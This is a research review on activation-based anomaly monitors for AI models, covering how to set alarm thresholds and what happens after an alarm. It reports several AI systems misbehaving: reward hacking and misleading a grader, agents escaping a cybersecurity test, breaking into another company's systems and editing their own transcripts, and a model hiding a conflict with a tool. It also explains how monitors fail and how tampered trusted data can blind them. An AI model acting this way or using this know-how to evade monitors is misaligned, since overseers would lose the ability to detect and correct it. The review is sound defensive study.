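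Other work gives reason to expect false alarms. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used curvature with respect to the weights to find atypical inputs. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured how this curvature changes as images become less familiar. For one classifier, the curvature in the sharpest direction was about 200 on familiar images, 1,200 on unfamiliar images of similar objects and 3,400 on very different images.

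With higher curvature, the same change in the weights can alter the loss more, so the loss on unfamiliar images should vary widely, much as it does on backdoored ones. Concordance, unlike correlation, depends on the size of this variation, so the version that did best against image backdoors may also be the most likely to flag harmless new inputs.

### Trusted data and computing costs

The reference set can be small. On one backdoored classifier, 50 images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 helped little. The main tests used a larger sampling set of about 2,500 images or 4,096 texts. Someone has to vouch for both the outputs on these examples and the mechanisms that produced them.

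Mistakes in the reference set matter most when they match the anomaly. When 5% of the reference images contained the same trigger as the test images, the plain average's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93, and the best-class version's fell from almost 1.00 to 0.88. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. Undetected tampering in the trusted data would therefore mainly make later tampering of the same kind harder to detect. Bernstein and colleagues saw a related effect in a network trained with 10% wrong labels. In one late layer, memorised and ordinary examples separated less clearly when the curvature calculation included the mislabelled images.

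The method is also slow, because the model has to process every input again after each change to the weights, and each change requires a gradient. On one H100 processor, checking an input took about 12 seconds with Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma. At 26 seconds per input, checking a million requests a day would require about 300 of these processors, even though Llama 3.1 8B is far smaller than today's leading models. These timings come from batches of 939 inputs that shared the same sampled weights. Checking a single request would take longer unless the developer had stored those weights in advance.

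Using fewer samples would help. On one image backdoor, performance levelled off after about 250 samples, an eighth of the number used in the main image tests.

Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method as a second stage, to check suspicious cases flagged by an activation monitor that uses little compute. The monitor's threshold would be low enough to catch most anomalies. If it flagged 1% of a million daily requests, three processors could handle the second stage, instead of the 300 needed to run the method on every request.

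The second stage can't recover what the first one misses. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55 on the contextual trigger. If a first stage with that AUROC sent 10% of normal requests to the second stage, it would send only about 14% of the backdoored ones, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread. The slower method would then never examine most of the cases where it had the largest advantage.

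Confirmation also reduces false alarms only if the two detectors make different mistakes. If each independently flags 5% of normal requests, both will flag the same request only 0.25% of the time. If both react to the same unfamiliar language or topic, the rate could stay close to 5%. Keenan and colleagues have not yet measured how much the two kinds of detector overlap.

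## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

Suppose a model handles a million requests a day, and ten of its outputs come from an anomalous mechanism. A detector that catches 90% of the anomalies with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so reviewers would have to look at roughly 1,100 cases for every anomaly they find.

If the scores of normal and anomalous requests follow bell curves with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.995, which is excellent by the usual standard. But AUROC doesn't reflect how rare anomalies are. The table shows how this detector and one with an AUROC of 0.92 perform as the threshold gets stricter.

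| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Anomalies caught out of 10 (AUROC 0.995) | Anomalies caught out of 10 (AUROC 0.92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 2.6 | 0.1 |

The best threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Reviewing 1,100 alarms to find one anomaly may be worthwhile if missing it could mean a catastrophe. But if every alarm blocks a request, 10,000 wrongly blocked requests a day may be too many, unless a second detector clears most of them first.

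People who review alarms also stop taking them seriously when most are false. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small computer network with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each break-in affecting about ten records. Even if a detector caught every break-in, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, catching only 70% would lower the share of real alarms to 58%, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate in this example. Based on research on power stations and factories, Axelsson expected most operators to have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of what counts as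 a low false-alarm rate.

### Many checks on one task

A monitor that checks an AI agent at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a false-alarm rate *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If checks are independent and each has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. At 1% per check, with one check per step, 87% of harmless 200-step tasks would set off the alarm.

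Checks on the same task are often related, though. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that the false alarm rate per check then sets only wide bounds on the rate per task. With ten checks at 5% each, the rate per task could be as low as 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, or as high as 50%, if they never do. Collecting more data on individual checks does not narrow this range.

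The solution is for the developer to take the most suspicious score from each harmless task and choose a threshold that only the permitted share of these tasks would cross. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested this on step-by-step maths solutions and on conversations, using scores from models that read the text. False alarms stayed within the target. When the monitor caught a wrong maths solution, it did so after about half of the steps, earlier than more complicated methods did. But using one threshold for all tasks will probably cause most of the false alarms to fall on long tasks, because they have more steps at which a score can be high.

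### How many normal cases are enough?

A developer also needs enough normal cases to know the false-alarm rate. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among *m* independent normal cases. It is too low if more than a share α of future normal cases would exceed it. For that to happen, all *m* cases must have scored below the top α of the distribution, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this risk at or below δ, the developer needs

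*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence (δ = 5%), the minimum is 29 cases for a false-alarm rate of 10%, 59 for 5%, and 299 for 1%. The minimum is about 300,000 for the rate of 1 in 100,000 in Axelsson's example.

These are the minimums for certifying any threshold, and a threshold at the highest score may catch very little. More cases allow a lower threshold. With 100 cases, Gao could use the second-highest score for a 5% rate and the fifth-highest for 10%.

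Schirmer and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, which limits the false-alarm rate only on average over many possible sets of calibration cases. It requires just 19 cases for a rate of 5%. But a developer has only one set, and with 19 cases the actual rate has a 38% chance of being above 5%.

The cases used to set the threshold must be independent, so ten steps of one task do not count as ten cases. They must also be separate from the cases used to build the detector. For example, an alarm for unseen triples of features would never go off on the trusted set that defines which triples count as seen, but would go off on every new prompt. Vouching for every case is realistic with 299 cases, but much harder with 300,000.

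### Four monitors put to the test

Gao applied these rules to probes in four settings, fixing each threshold before looking at the test results. The table gives the results for each setting's main probe, which used only activations.

| What the probe predicts | Normal cases for setting the threshold | AUROC | Caught at the 5% threshold | Caught at the 10% threshold | Actual false alarms at the 10% threshold |
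|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the stakes of a request are high | 69 | 0.94 | 50% | 65% | 2.0% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 8.7% |
| Whether an agent will obey instructions planted in a tool's output | 100 | 0.80 | 5% | 53% | 18.7% |
| Whether an agent will fail a task in a web browser | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

In the third setting, an agent built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B received a tool's output containing a planted instruction. The probe scored the agent's activations before its next action. Gao let the agent attempt each case ten times. An alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for that case, as it would for a system that retries its tasks.

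Another probe in this setting, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92. At its 5% threshold, it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe. This can happen because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold had to allow for the highest score among up to ten safe attempts. With only 38 cases, the true detection rate could be as high as 9%. Gao had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases in advance and therefore labelled the test as having insufficient support.

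Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms also gave far more in this setting, with 18.7% for the main activation probe and 20.0% both for a monitor that used only visible information and for that monitor combined with the probe. Gao calculated that the probe would produce so many false alarms only about 0.2% of the time if the test cases came from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Both sets came from the same benchmark, with the same agent and type of attack, but they contained different user tasks, which was apparently enough to make the threshold unreliable.

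In the browser setting, 23 normal cases were too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor therefore produced no false alarms and no detections.

Gao also found one case where a monitor with a lower AUROC worked better as an alarm. Training the refusal monitor for low false-alarm rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The experiment was exploratory, and a similar attempt at the 5% threshold made detection worse. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose between monitors by AUROC alone.

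### Thresholds for unknown mechanisms

All of Gao's monitors are designed to detect something that researchers had already described and had labelled examples of. Developers have no labelled examples of unknown mechanisms, so they cannot check how many anomalies a given alarm threshold would catch.

Roger and colleagues partly got around this in their tests on faked measurements. They fitted two bell curves, one for faked cases and one for honest ones, to the scores of unlabelled cases in which every measurement looked good. On their diamond programs, a threshold meant to miss 5% of the faked cases missed 3.8% with one detector and 3.5% with another. But faked cases were common enough there to form a visible cluster, which ten anomalies in a million requests would not do. Roger and colleagues also expected real data to be harder because each kind of case might form several clusters.

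The remaining option is to set the threshold on trusted data. This can control false alarms on similar inputs, but it gives no information about missed anomalies. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) explains that no method can learn to detect every possible kind of unseen input, so some assumption about the anomalies is unavoidable.

The limit on false alarms also fails for harmless new inputs, even if the detector ranks them below most anomalies. Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 0 for trusted inputs, 2 for harmless new inputs and 4 for anomalies. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of trusted inputs and 95% of anomalies, but also 37% of harmless new inputs. The AUROC is still 0.92, because it measures only how often an anomaly scores higher than a harmless new input.

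The 2023 experiments on quirky models have this gap because Mallen and colleagues reported only the AUROC on hard questions. A threshold set on the trusted easy questions could have flagged most of Alice's hard questions without changing the AUROC.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that statistical guarantees of this kind weaken gradually as new data move away from the calibration data. For example, if the probability of any event differs by at most 0.2 between trusted inputs and harmless new ones, a 1% false-alarm rate can rise to at most 21%. But nobody can measure this difference for inputs that haven't arrived yet.

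The way developers choose trusted data makes the difference larger. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) points out that cases collected in a way that guarantees they are normal may not resemble normal cases in general. For example, a developer might take prompts only from users with a good record, or only tasks that are easy to check. If the developer knows how the trusted cases differ from normal cases in general, giving more weight to underrepresented cases can correct the threshold, but this doesn't help with types of input that have no trusted examples.

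A detector for a known danger can raise many more false alarms in use than its threshold was set to allow. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used 200 curated instructions to set a jailbreak detector's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. On harmless prompts from real users, the rate was between 12% and 27%, depending on the model being monitored.

Updating the model can also invalidate a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their thresholds unchanged while replacing the model underneath. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons, since an update that raises every score equally doesn't change their ranking. Shire and Kim could restore the false-alarm rate by scoring stored harmless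 prompts with the new model and using those scores to set a new threshold.

### A threshold for each type of task

If scores differ between types of task, an obvious remedy is to give each type its own threshold. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) supports this with tests of a probe in 20 domains. The probe ranked cases fairly well when moved between any two domains, with an AUROC of at least 0.79. But a threshold set for 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median false-alarm rate of 7% in the others, and 26% to 31% in the worst of them. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), setting the threshold on harmless prompts from the domain being monitored lowered the false-alarm rate from around 30% to the intended 5%.

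Even random scores would reach the intended rate, so reaching it doesn't show that a detector works. At the same 5% rate, the methods compared in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* caught between 6% and 86% of unsafe prompts.

Context can also change what a score means. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, monitored agents in a text game that let them pick an easy grader or falsely claim to have finished. Some of the agents had learned reward hacking in earlier training. Flagging the 20% of moments with the highest internal reward-hacking signal caught 20% of bad next actions, no better than chance. Adding the model's uncertainty and facts about the situation raised this to 31%. For outright cheating, though, the internal signal alone caught 68%, and the extra information reduced this to 60%.

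Setting a separate threshold for each type of task requires trusted cases of each type. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, a developer with 100 types of task needs at least 299 trusted cases of each, or 29,900 in all. Dividing tasks more finely requires still more cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that no useful method can guarantee a false-alarm rate for every individual input without further assumptions. The main weakness of separate thresholds for mechanistic anomaly detection is that a new type of task has no threshold of its own when it first appears.

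Unlabelled data from the new domain can help a little. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) moved detectors to unfamiliar domains and reset their thresholds using 200 unlabelled records of agents at work. One detector's false-alarm rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%, which is still far too high. Another detector caught only 12–27% of attacks when attacks made up 2% of the data.

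### Thresholds that adapt

A threshold can also follow the data as they change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for keeping a long-run error rate on target. Applied to an alarm, it would be

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target false-alarm rate, αₜ is the rate the developer currently uses to set the threshold, and γ controls how fast αₜ adjusts. The error errₜ is 1 if a harmless request sets off the alarm and 0 otherwise. If α is 1%, one false alarm lowers αₜ by as much as 99 harmless requests without an alarm raise it. The false alarms from a burst of harmless but unfamiliar inputs therefore lower αₜ, which makes the alarm harder to set off.

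The rule requires someone to decide whether each flagged request was harmless. Each time reviewers mistake tampering for harmless novelty, the next case of tampering becomes less likely to set off the alarm. A developer could avoid the reviews by adjusting the threshold to keep flagging 1% of all requests, but this could hide a growing problem. If the model began to misbehave on 5% of requests, the alarm could catch at most a fifth of those requests, and the number of alarms would not change.

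Slow changes are hard to detect even against a fixed baseline. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots and tested several alarms based on a model's error in predicting the next reading. The alarms almost never detected corruption below a certain rate of change, but almost always detected it slightly above that rate. They never detected corruption that swung back and forth, even when it was large. One robot, a one-legged hopper, fell over about 25 steps after moderately strong corruption began, before any alarm went off. These alarms used a baseline from before the corruption, and one that adapted to recent readings would presumably have missed even more. Alarms on a deployed model could similarly miss behaviour that changes gradually over many months.

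### Adding to the trusted set

Instead of moving the threshold, developers can add unfamiliar but harmless cases to the trusted data, as Feng and colleagues did with 20 conversations in Swahili. But some of the added cases may not be harmless. Axelsson described the same weakness in early computer intrusion detectors, which an attacker could teach to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

A few bad cases in the data used to set a threshold can make a monitor miss nearly everything it should catch. Shire and Kim set a threshold for 1% false alarms on 1,000 stored prompts, which puts it near the tenth-highest score. When they replaced ten of the harmless prompts with the highest-scoring harmful ones, the threshold rose to the level of the harmful prompts' scores, and the monitor then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. In a trusted set of the same size, ten unnoticed cases of tampering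 could raise the threshold of an alarm for new mechanisms in the same way.

Accidental contamination does less damage but is also hard to notice, because it can lower the false-alarm rate while making the detector miss more outliers. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured its effect on detectors of unfamiliar images. With a target of 1% false alarms and 3% of the reference images contaminated, the actual false-alarm rate was only 0.5%, but the detector would have caught 1.5 times as many outliers with a clean reference set.

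Simply removing the most suspicious 3% of the reference images also removed unusual normal ones, and false alarms rose to 2.7%. Having people check the 50 most suspicious images and remove only the true outliers recovered nearly all the lost detections and kept false alarms at 1%. This is probably the best way to maintain a trusted set, but it assumes that people can recognise bad cases, which they may not be able to do with well-faked sensor readings.

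### Declining to judge

When a threshold has too little support, the monitor can return "no judgement". This is more honest than using a threshold that nobody can justify. But if the system treats "no judgement" as "no alarm", as in Gao's browser setting, the model runs unmonitored in those cases. If the system instead sends every such case to a person or blocks it, the effect is the same as an alarm.

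*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) presents a method that limits both false alarms and missed detections by withholding a decision in unclear cases. By the same formula as before, a developer needs at least 59 normal cases and 59 anomalies to certify a 5% limit on both kinds of error with 95% confidence. The developer has no examples of a mechanism that nobody has seen yet, so they cannot certify how often the alarm will miss it, however much trusted data they have.

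## What do developers run on deployed models, and what follows an alarm?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described monitors that read a model's activations while it runs. The best-documented ones look for dangers specified in advance. No developer is known to run an alarm for unspecified mechanisms on a deployed model, but companies keep much of their monitoring private, so such an alarm may exist.

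### Monitors in production

A monitor that checks every request has to use little compute, so developers arrange their monitors in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, in which classifiers that need little compute screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. Some of the classifiers are linear probes. The system evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because attackers could exploit an earlier version that evaluated answers alone.

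Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini follow much the same plan. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, compares the two systems. Anthropic's probes read every layer and check for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer, use only the input, and check for cyberattacks, which the review describes as a harder problem. Existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried. Both systems target misuse by people, and neither addresses a model that learned during training to evade probes.

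OpenAI's system, which covers models used inside the company, is closer to the concerns of mechanistic anomaly detection because it looks for misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The probes check every token the model produces, according to *Rogue AI Agents*, an essay by an interpretability researcher. If a case reaches a reviewer that reads all of it, that reviewer might well detect something nobody had thought to look for.

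Anthropic has gone furthest in using tools that don't need a fixed target. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team wants them partly because reading a model's written reasoning may soon catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

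The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. *Rogue AI Agents* describes AISI experiments on models that deliberately underperform. Deception probes did well at first, while a text-only monitor got worse as the tasks got harder. The probes also got worse on larger models and harder tasks.

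Only the developer can run such monitors on a closed model, because its customers never see the activations. Customers who run an open model can build their own. *Rogue AI Agents* describes probes trained to predict, just before an AI agent uses a tool, how risky the action is. The probes were right 90.3% of the time on one open model and 88.5% on another. Simple probes on the activations were more accurate than probes on the features of sparse autoencoders.

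### What the newer tools can notice

Goodfire built probes that detect reward hacking. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three leading open models and three sets of agent tasks. These figures include cases where the model copied a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

The researchers found a direction in activation space by comparing average activations on simple, artificial examples of code. To check what it represented, they looked for ordinary web text that activated it strongly. One passage was about computer chips built to do well on speed tests and little else. Another described a program that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in an almost imperceptible signal. Neither passage resembles the artificial examples, which is good evidence that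 the direction represents something general about gaming a measure. The probes also detected hacks that a language model missed when it read the agents' reasoning.

These probes may therefore recognise a new kind of cheating, but not a new mechanism unrelated to cheating. An alarm based on a trusted set would be more likely to go off for an honest attempt if most of the trusted attempts involved unnoticed hacking.

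Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained a similar monitor on two versions of each of three small models, one finetuned on ordinary instructions and one on reward hacking, and tested it on versions finetuned on mixtures of the two. Measured against GPT-4o's judgement of the answers, the monitor's F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.96 on every version whose training included reward hacking. Because the monitor learned from two differently finetuned models, it may partly be detecting the finetuning rather than the reward hacking.

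Many single neurons now appear to be readable, so they can serve as detectors without training or labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons based on the passages that activated them and what they contributed to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone still has to specify what kind of harm to look for. An auditor can also compare every neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped find hidden behaviours without a description of them. That comparison shows what changed in training, so it doesn't identify what is unusual about a single request.

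### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders come closest to noticing something that nobody specified. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a description. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards both for a close match, measured by

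share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained versions reached 0.6 to 0.8. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, so the researchers began by training both copies on summaries of ordinary text. That step alone gave values of about 0.3 to 0.4.

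Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model strongly represented the user as really being a Russian speaker, even before the question mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. Nobody had designed the autoencoder to look for languages. But the Russian answers had already made it obvious that something was wrong, so the autoencoder helped only with the diagnosis.

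In a less obvious case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had instructions not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had not. The descriptions indicated that the model was thinking about a grader and meant the variable to mislead it, although the model wrote none of this down.

Somebody still has to decide which descriptions should trigger an alarm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for signs that the model believes it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. This flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the descriptions probably reflected the topic and not the model's beliefs about its own situation. At a rate of 4%, 40,000 of every million transcripts would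 be flagged, but with a sample of only 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

| Tool | What somebody has to specify | What else it might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Probes against misuse | A type of misuse, with examples | Little outside that type |
| Goodfire's probes | Reward hacking, with simple examples | Unfamiliar kinds of reward hacking |
| Neurons | A description of the harm | Hidden behaviours, when an auditor compares two versions of a model |
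| Natural language autoencoders | What counts as alarming in the text | Anything the description happens to mention |

### How much comes from the original computation?

All these tools rely on the activations containing information that the text does not. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested this in a setting much like the diamond problem. In one task, a model read a story from an online forum, received a hint about which answer the user preferred, and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers kept only the cases where the model gave the hinted answer, and a monitor had to determine whether the model would have given that answer without the hint. In a second task, the hint was an instruction to accept a proposed code change.

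The monitors were small trainable additions to the model that could use its whole internal state after it had answered. Some had access to the computation that produced the answer, while others had access only to a new computation in which the same model read an altered record of the exchange. The table shows the main comparison across four open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters.

| What the monitor could use | AUROC |
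|---|---|
| The original computation | 0.96–0.98 |
| The same exchange, after a note saying it was a replay | 0.95–0.97 |
| The same exchange, copied into a single message | 0.95–0.97 |
| A paraphrase of the exchange | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only how strongly the model had preferred its answer | 0.92–0.96 |

The original computation beat the best of the altered versions by at most 0.014. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a monitor detects what happened on one particular occasion, because the monitor may have learned which situations tend to sway the model. Activations could still be useful, since a model that reads the same words again probably repeats much of the same work.

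The advantage was larger in cases where paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour. The general situation can't determine the model's answer in these cases, because it stayed the same while the behaviour changed. These cases are the most relevant to an alarm for new mechanisms, and an average over all cases hides them. The experiment used models that answered with a single token and no written reasoning, so the advantage could be different for an agent that works for hours.

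### How many cases need a second look?

In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It flagged 9.2 million for a second look and found four incidents. The search covered transcripts, not activations, but an alarm on activations would have to process the same volume.

The first pass flagged 1.9% of transcripts, or 2.3 million flagged transcripts for every incident. At one minute each, people would have needed about 77 working years to review them, so most of the second pass has to be automated. To flag only 1,000 harmless transcripts, the first pass would have needed a false-alarm rate of about two in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that a threshold meets that rate would take about 1.4 million cases that someone had confirmed were normal, whereas the monitors in Gao's audit had at most 372.

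### Following one alarm

One of Anthropic's test cases shows what a reviewer would have to work out after an alarm. A user gives Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asks it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers have rigged the tool to return 492. The model replies that the answer is 491 and doesn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions tell it to report results accurately. The researchers found this behaviour through automated tests, but suppose an alarm on the model's activations had flagged it.

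#### Hold or release

After an alarm, the system must first either hold the answer or release it. Holding a correct sum makes the user wait briefly, but a payment or a change to a live system may be impossible to undo once released. A sensible rule would be to hold actions that can't be reversed and release the rest with a record for review.

Developers can hold an action only if the alarm goes off in time. Wilhelm and colleagues found that signs of reward hacking appeared early in a Llama model's reasoning and then faded, but grew stronger towards the end in a Qwen model. A monitor that averages over the whole response would raise the alarm too late to stop anything an agent did along the way.

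Some incidents leave more time to respond. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's current monitor of written reasoning was not running at the time, but *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

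#### Find out what drove the output

The reviewer then needs the model's internal activity, which takes up far more space than text. If a model has 60 layers with 5,000 two-byte activations each, a transcript of 100,000 tokens produces 60 gigabytes. But a developer may not have to store all this. Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt the internal activity by running the exact text through the model again, and their monitors worked almost as well on the rebuilt activity as on the live activity.

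Reconstructing a model's computation by rerunning a transcript requires the same weights and an accurate transcript, and the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had neither in full. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. Henry points out that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had also looked for ways to edit their transcripts. METR found successful edits, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better ones it had missed. Running an edited transcript through the model would reconstruct a computation that never happened, so developers should keep the records where agents can't reach them.

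Even with full access, the investigation might have been difficult. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents in complex environments and reason at length. They also explained that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to more immediately useful problems.

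#### Novelty or a new mechanism?

For the rigged tool, the text descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and then went back to that answer. The researchers checked this by tracing which features influenced the reply. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was processing the problem. Both the model's own answer and the tool's result influenced the reply, but the model's own answer had more influence.

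This helps a reviewer a good deal. The arithmetic is familiar, and an alarm triggered only by the tool's surprising number would be false. The model's choice to use its own answer without mentioning the conflict may be new. Whether it is a new mechanism depends on whether the trusted set includes tools that return wrong results, and on how the model handled them. The answer was correct here, but the same mechanism would be harmful if the tool were right and the model wrong.

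The descriptions could also have misled the reviewer. At the token where the model gave its answer, they mentioned deception and knowing that something was incorrect, so someone who read only that description might conclude that the model had planned to lie. The researchers found no such mentions at earlier tokens and concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy when it answered. That seems the better reading, but the descriptions leave out 20% to 40% of the variance in the activations, so an earlier plan to lie could be missing from them.

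Descriptions also contain false statements. One, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting general themes more than details, and giving more weight to a statement that recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true statements from a description also tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. The researchers tested these rules on statements about the text, which can be checked by reading it. The rules may work less well for statements about what the model was thinking, which nobody can check this way.

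The autoencoder's descriptions are most likely to fail when a mechanism is new. The autoencoder was trained on activations from ordinary text, so it may describe an unfamiliar pattern in familiar terms. Its training also favours the directions that vary most, so it may miss some signs of misbehaviour that lie in directions that normally vary very little. A poor reconstruction would show the reviewer that the description had missed something, but harmless unfamiliar inputs may also be reconstructed poorly.

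A reviewer can get better evidence by changing the description and testing the effect. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, with "mouse" or "house" as the most common new ending. A success shows that the described thought influenced the output, but a failure is much weaker evidence because the method often fails even when the description is right.

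#### Retrain or extend the trusted set

If the reviewer decides the mechanism is harmless, the developer can add similar cases to the trusted set. For the rigged tool, these should include cases where the model reports the conflict, and someone has to check how the model arrived at each answer. Adding the flagged transcript would train the alarm to ignore cases where the model doesn't mention a tool's mistake.

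If the mechanism is harmful, the developer should look for its cause before retraining. The mismatched training data caused the Russian answers, for example. Goodfire suggests using its probes to pause a training run when the model is cheating, and to find tasks that encourage cheating because they are broken or impossible. The developer can repair those tasks before training continues.

Training the model directly against the behaviour may only conceal it. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some appeared to work much like a backdoor. Rewarding the model for not setting off the alarm is riskier still, because models may learn to game the monitor, as *Rogue AI Agents* warns. If the alarm stops going off after retraining, the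 developer needs separate evidence that the mechanism is gone, such as tests on cases not used in the retraining. The developer also has to reset the threshold, as after any update to the model.
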